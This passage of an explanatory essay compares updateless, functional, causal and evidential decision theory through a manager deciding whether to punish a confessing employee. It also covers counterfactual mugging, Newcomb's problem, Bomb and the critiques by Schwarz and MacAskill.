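The updating manager takes the employee's confession as given and punishes him. The updateless manager compares a policy of punishing, under which he wouldn't confess, with a policy of sparing him, under which he would. She chooses to spare him, and needs no contract or reputation to hold her to it.

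An updateless agent can still learn from what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one by one from an urn of five red and five white, and a program has to output the probability that the next ball is red. The policy with the best expected score under the prior is to output the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball is drawn, that is 4/9, the same answer an updating program would give. Updating and updateless reasoning recommend different actions only when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens elsewhere.

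### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

Given an input *X*, Dai's first version chose the best output on *X* without regard to what it would return on other inputs. In February 2010 he reported a case in which this goes wrong.

Someone copies you and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 asks what choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B look equally good to copy 1, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

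Version 1.1 chooses the whole policy before it looks at the input. There are four policies here, and two of them give the copies different answers, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2". Both copies choose the same one of these two, give the answer it assigns to their own number, and get their $10.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the corrected rule as

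EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

Here *f* is a policy, *E* is one way the world could go, and *U*(*E*) is how good that would be. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the program follows *f*, and the sum runs over every *E*. The program searches once for the *f* with the highest total, and afterwards only has to look up its answers in that policy.

The correction also matters to the manager, because she can learn of a mistake either from the employee's confession or by finding it herself. Suppose an employee with nothing to gain by confessing keeps quiet.

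| If he confesses | If she finds out | What he does | Manager gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | Punish | Confesses | 10 |
| Spare | Spare | Hides it | 0 |
| Punish | Punish | Hides it | 0 |
| Punish | Spare | Hides it | 0 |

Suppose she starts from the bottom row and considers changing one response at a time. If she spares confessions, she still gets 0, because he has nothing to fear from hiding. If she punishes what she finds, she also gets 0, because he still fears confessing. She reaches 10 only by considering both changes together.

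### When UDT punishes

UDT favours mercy only to the extent that mercy produces confessions. If 60% of employees would confess whoever the manager was, sparing them is worth 6 on average and punishing them is worth 7.2, so a manager following UDT punishes them. Likewise, the hitchhiker keeps his money under UDT if his driver stops for everyone from his town.

Most real offices will have some employees of each kind. Each confession is worth 10 if the manager shows mercy and 12 if the manager punishes. A manager following UDT therefore spares people who confess if more than one in six of those who would confess to a merciful manager would hide the mistake from a harsh one.

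Suppose half of the staff can perfectly predict whether their manager will punish a confession, and the other half would confess to any manager. A merciful manager hears from all of them and gets an average payoff of 10 per employee. A harsh one hears only from the second half and averages 6. When an employee confesses to the harsh manager, she can correctly infer that he belongs to the second half, since the others would have kept quiet. She concludes that mercy would have gained her nothing with him, so she punishes him. Each step of her reasoning is sound, but reasoning this way leaves her with 4 less per employee on average than the merciful manager. Under UDT, she chooses her policy before making the inference, so she spares him.

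If she could tell the two kinds of employees apart by a sign they could not fake, UDT would have her punish the ones who would have confessed anyway and spare the rest. But signs of a troubled conscience are easy to hide, and employees would hide them when confessing once they learned that she punished people who showed them.

### Punishing a cheat

The theory runs into difficulty when the other side reasons the same way. In an early discussion, Dai considered a game in which one player decides whether to cheat another, who can then punish the cheat but leaves himself worse off by doing so. The second player intends to punish but changes his mind once he has been cheated, which Dai blamed on updating. If the first player can predict him, UDT favours a policy of punishing, for the same reason that it favours retaliation in Alice's case.

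But Dai saw that the cheat could use the same argument. The cheat could decide to cheat whatever he predicts, expecting the other player to foresee this and realise that punishment would be pointless. UDT therefore removes the conflict between the second player's earlier and later wishes, but does not settle which player gets his way. Backward induction would favour the cheat, but Dai thought it no longer seemed reasonable under UDT, and it was unclear to him what could replace it.

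The employee could likewise resolve to hide his mistakes unless the manager pays a bonus of 9 for each confession. If she learns of this policy before choosing her own, she does best to pay, since she then gets 1 rather than 0. If, before choosing his policy, he learns that she never pays bonuses, he does best to confess for nothing. UDT favours mercy over punishment here, but it doesn't determine how they should divide the gain, and trying to commit first can start a commitment race.

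If the second player was certain that nobody would cheat a person who punishes, and someone cheats him anyway, he has to conclude that he was wrong about the cheat. Perhaps the cheat wasn't predicting him at all, in which case punishment achieves nothing. An updateless player should have allowed for this when he chose his policy, as Alice did by assuming that Bob would steal 5% of the time even from someone who retaliates.

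### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the hardest test of the theory, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she pays you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have given her the $100 had it landed heads. The coin lands heads. She shows it to you, explains the rules, and asks for the $100.

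Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Under UDT, you should therefore hand over the $100. Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Under both CDT and EDT, you should refuse to pay, although you should have signed a binding agreement to pay if offered one early enough. Under EDT, you should sign at any time before you see the coin, but under CDT you should sign only before the predictor has studied you, because after that your signature can no longer affect her prediction.

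This is harder to accept than paying the driver. The hitchhiker is alive because of his policy, and the manager who doesn't punish a confession has at least heard it. Someone who pays after seeing heads gets nothing in return, because they could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed tails.

But some ordinary cases have this structure. Suppose a hailstorm will ruin one of two neighbouring farms this year, each equally likely to be hit, and both farmers are about to retire. The lucky one can give his neighbour grain, which leaves him 10 worse off and her 60 better off. Before the storm, both would agree that whoever is spared will help, since the agreement has an expected value of ½ × 60 − ½ × 10 = 25 to each. After the storm, the lucky farmer can say that he no longer needs insurance. His neighbour can answer that she would have helped him, because she had judged that he would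 do the same. Under UDT, he should give her the grain. Many people would agree, though they might give fairness as the reason.

Someone who follows CDT might also pay the mugger, for a different reason. If the predictor makes her prediction by simulating you in detail, you may be the simulation. Paying would then earn the real you $10,000. If you care what the real you receives, paying is the better bet when you think there is more than about a 1% chance that you are simulated. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor who only judges character, like the neighbour.

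### How functional decision theory differs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separated two ideas that functional decision theory (FDT) combines. They described FDT as a version of CDT that chooses the best rule for acting instead of the best act, and that counts logical consequences as effects. In their notation, it chooses the rule *π* with the highest value of

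E(*U* | do(*π*))

where "do" means that we imagine changing the rule from outside. The observation does not appear in the formula, so FDT is updateless too, and it also tells the manager to spare the employee. So would CDT if it chose rules without updating, as long as her rule already affects his prediction.

The logical notion of an effect matters when two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting is better if changing one program's rule leaves the other's unchanged, but cooperating is better if the change applies wherever the same code runs. Under FDT, the change applies to both programs, so they cooperate. They usually cooperate under UDT too, because learning one program's output also reveals its twin's.

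UDT is closer to EDT in this respect. It evaluates an answer by what the agent should expect given that its way of deciding returns that answer, while FDT evaluates the answer by what it would bring about. The two theories could give the manager different advice. Suppose that some firms hire lenient managers and frank employees, while an equal number hire harsh managers and secretive employees. Employees confess 80% of the time in the first kind of firm and 40% in the second, regardless of what their own manager is like. If the manager treats her policy as evidence about her firm, sparing is worth 8 and punishing 4.8. If she counts only what her policy brings about, confessions come 60% of the time either way, so sparing is worth 6 and punishing 7.2. A defender of UDT could reply that a manager who calculates her policy learns nothing from it about whom the firm hires, in which case she should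 punish under both theories.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raised a problem with how FDT compares options. If FDT recommends that the manager spare people, then "FDT recommends punishing" is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. Yet to compare the options, she has to ask what would happen if it were true. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so it would follow both that he confesses and that he doesn't. Nobody has a good account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares left the question open.

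Schwarz wondered why they had not had her suppose instead that she is the kind of person who punishes. That is an ordinary possibility, and the employee's prediction depends only on that. It would also avoid a strange result that Schwarz found. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born. He is glad to exist, so FDT tells him to have children. FDT has him decide as if his existence were still open, even though he knows that he exists.

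### Following through when nothing binds you

Schwarz's main objection is to the choice FDT recommends. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you know you will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, you should refuse. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since once you are being blackmailed, you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises both accept.

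Yudkowsky and Soares argued that agents who follow FDT end up better off. Schwarz replied that who ends up better off depends on which agents we compare. Harsh managers do better among those who have heard a confession, but merciful managers do better among all those with a perceptive employee. He agreed that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but he did not think it shows what the agent should do once it faces the choice.

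Schwarz developed this in a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. In that puzzle, you can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Schwarz accepted that you should bind yourself beforehand to take only the closed box if you can. But then you no longer decide anything when the time comes, because you are only carrying out a plan. He held that someone who has not bound himself and still has a choice should take both.

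Schwarz also doubted that people should commit themselves in advance against every such puzzle. In a variant he called Newcomb's Revenge, the demon fills the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in the variant, so people with that disposition leave with $1,001,000 and the others with $1,000. He argued that we cannot say which disposition is better without knowing which demon we are more likely to meet.

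UDT can take this into account because it chooses one policy for all situations. If the two demons are equally likely, people who would take both boxes in the original do $1,000 better in total over the two puzzles, so UDT would take both. If the original has a probability of about 50.03% or more, UDT takes only the closed box. Schwarz's example therefore shows that the best disposition depends on which situations one expects to face, which a defender of UDT can accept. A reader of his post answered that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons who punish it are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, fairness and one another, so their dealings may have the puzzle's structure less often than the reader thought.

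That reply suggests another way to get a merciful manager. Schwarz would build an agent who follows CDT but cares about others. If the manager would feel bad about punishing someone who trusted her, and that feeling is worse than giving up 2, then sparing him is the better act and she needs no new theory of choice. Schwarz thought evolution might have solved such problems in people by giving them pride and concern for others. But this doesn't help a manager without such feelings, and feelings strong enough to outweigh a gain of 2 might not outweigh a gain of 30.

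In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill also distinguishes the best act from the best character. We can use CDT to judge acts, and separately to judge dispositions, rules or personalities. By that standard, it is best for the manager to be a merciful person, but her best response to this confession is to punish it.

MacAskill's best-known argument against FDT is a case called Bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a version in which you are the last person in the universe and must open one of two boxes. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left box holds a bomb if a long-dead predictor expected you to choose the right box, and is otherwise empty. You can see the bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. If you would accept that small a chance of burning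 to death to avoid some cleaning, choosing left is the better policy judged by your prior probabilities, so FDT tells you to open the left box and burn. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way around the deadlock by proposing that FDT and its relatives have always been theories of which commitments are worth making, not of which choices are rational. Everyone agrees that it would be good to have committed to refusing blackmail, so we could commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment will act as FDT recommends. She can admit that sparing the employee is irrational in itself and still do it out of loyalty to her earlier self.

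The proposal makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it assumes that people can bind themselves just by resolving to. The post compares this to telling yourself at night that you will get up early, which works for many people on most mornings. A resolution is much harder to keep in Bomb, and the post accepts that whether anyone could do so is an empirical question. The manager's case is easier, since keeping her word loses her only 2. But if she made no commitment before hearing the confession, it is unclear why she should start with this confession.

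Defenders of UDT can give MacAskill a different answer by denying that the best act and the best policy answer separate questions. He treats a decision problem as a person's beliefs and options at one moment, and a decision theory as giving advice for that moment. We could instead treat the problem as a whole story and see how different ways of deciding do in it. A harsh manager in the story of the perceptive employee never hears a confession, so advice on how she should respond to one is advice for a situation she can't be in. On this view, we can judge ways of deciding only by how they do over the whole story, and UDT does best by that test.

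This works well against a perfect predictor. But if the employee predicts her correctly 95% of the time, the harsh manager sometimes hears a confession, and MacAskill can ask again what she should do with it. Defenders also argue that a person is a collection of decisions with some shared purpose, so good advice should not set some of them against the others. A manager who wants on Monday to be known as merciful and then punishes on Tuesday is working against herself. But someone who cares only about what happens in the actual world, and not about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, could refuse the mugger without any conflict between her decisions. The argument therefore supports UDT for people who already care about all the possibilities they once considered open, but it gives other people no reason to start caring about them.

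### Which beliefs to decide by

UDT evaluates policies using the agent's beliefs from before the observation, but it does not specify how long before. The manager could use what she believed a minute before the employee came in, or on her first day in the job. This question does not arise for CDT and EDT, which use only her present beliefs.

The difficulty is clearest with mathematical facts. Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin and asks you for $100 because the digit is even. If your prior gives even odds on that digit, you should pay under UDT, although the digit could never have been odd. Now suppose she instead uses whether 7 × 8 is 56. Hardly anyone would pay, because hardly anyone would use a prior that treats the answer as uncertain. UDT needs a principle for deciding which facts the prior should take as known, and nobody has found one that its supporters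 agree on.

Critics argue that an agent that lets its acts depend on more information can respond better to the world, but others can also exploit its responses. Suppose punishing a serious mistake is worth 30 to the manager. If she lets the seriousness of a mistake affect her decision, she will punish serious mistakes and employees will hide exactly those, so she does better to ignore seriousness.

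But suppose she could also run a survey that reveals whether her staff can predict what she will do at all. She thinks there is a 70% chance that they predict her perfectly and a 30% chance that they confess half the time whatever she is like.

| Policy | Average for the manager |
|---|---|
| Always punish | 1.8 |
| Always spare | 8.5 |
| Spare unless the survey shows that they can't read her | 8.8 |

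In this case she does better by using the information. UDT gets both cases right if her prior is reasonable. But if she was certain on her first day that everyone could read her, the last two policies looked equally good to her, and she may have settled on always sparing people. If she did, and she was wrong that everyone could read her, she will keep getting 5 per employee instead of 6, no matter how many surveys she reads.

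She has to decide which facts to act on before she learns them. If she waited, her decision would depend on what she had learned. Learning that a mistake was serious, for example, would tempt her to decide that seriousness matters after all, and an employee who can predict her would foresee this.

Yudkowsky disagreed that updateless agents have to avoid information. He thought they could learn anything safely, because they respond to each fact as their earlier selves would have wished. The critics accept this, but point out that the earlier self had to choose those responses while knowing less, and may have chosen badly. They worry most about commitment races, where both sides may make this mistake.

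One suggestion is that an agent should update on what it works out by thinking, but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay when the mugger uses a coin and refuse when she uses a digit of pi that it has calculated. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The critics answer that the line between calculation and observation is not sharp. They also fear that agents that draw the line elsewhere could take advantage of an agent that updates on every calculation.

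Another proposal would let an agent revise its prior when it encounters a possibility it had never considered. This would help a manager who had never imagined that her staff might be unable to read her. But the employee would then have to trust her not to discover a new consideration just after he confesses. Some people in this debate have concluded that the problem lies more in game theory than in UDT. When each side's best policy depends on the other's, there may be no way of choosing policies that is safe against every opponent.

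### What would change the manager's decision

For the manager, most of these disputes make no difference. In the table, "UDT" assumes that her prior is accurate.

| Her situation | CDT and EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| The firm forbids punishing confessions | Spare | Spare |
| Punishing would deter enough later confessions | Spare | Spare |
| She would feel worse about punishing than about losing 2 | Spare | Spare |
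| None of these applies, and he confessed because he could tell she was merciful | Punish | Spare |
| None of these applies, and he would have confessed to anyone | Punish | Punish |

The theories disagree only in the fourth row. There, Schwarz and MacAskill would have her punish him, though both could agree that she was better off being someone who wouldn't. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, her decision depends on whether she has already made the general commitment.

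The fourth row may also be rare, because if he could tell that she was merciful, something about her must have shown it. If it was a dislike of hurting people who trust her, she is probably in the third row. If it was her record with other staff, she is probably in the second, unless she is about to leave. She is in the fourth row only if she is merciful because she accepts an argument like Dai's and he can tell that she accepts it.

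Whether she should pay the mugger has no bearing on what she does with a confession, because the confession is a benefit she has actually received. The difference between FDT and UDT matters to her only if her policy is evidence about her staff in some way other than through their predictions of what she will do. The choice of prior matters more. Under UDT, she should spare all the employees who confess if she thinks three in ten of them would have hidden their mistakes from a harsher manager, and punish them all if she thinks only one in ten would have.
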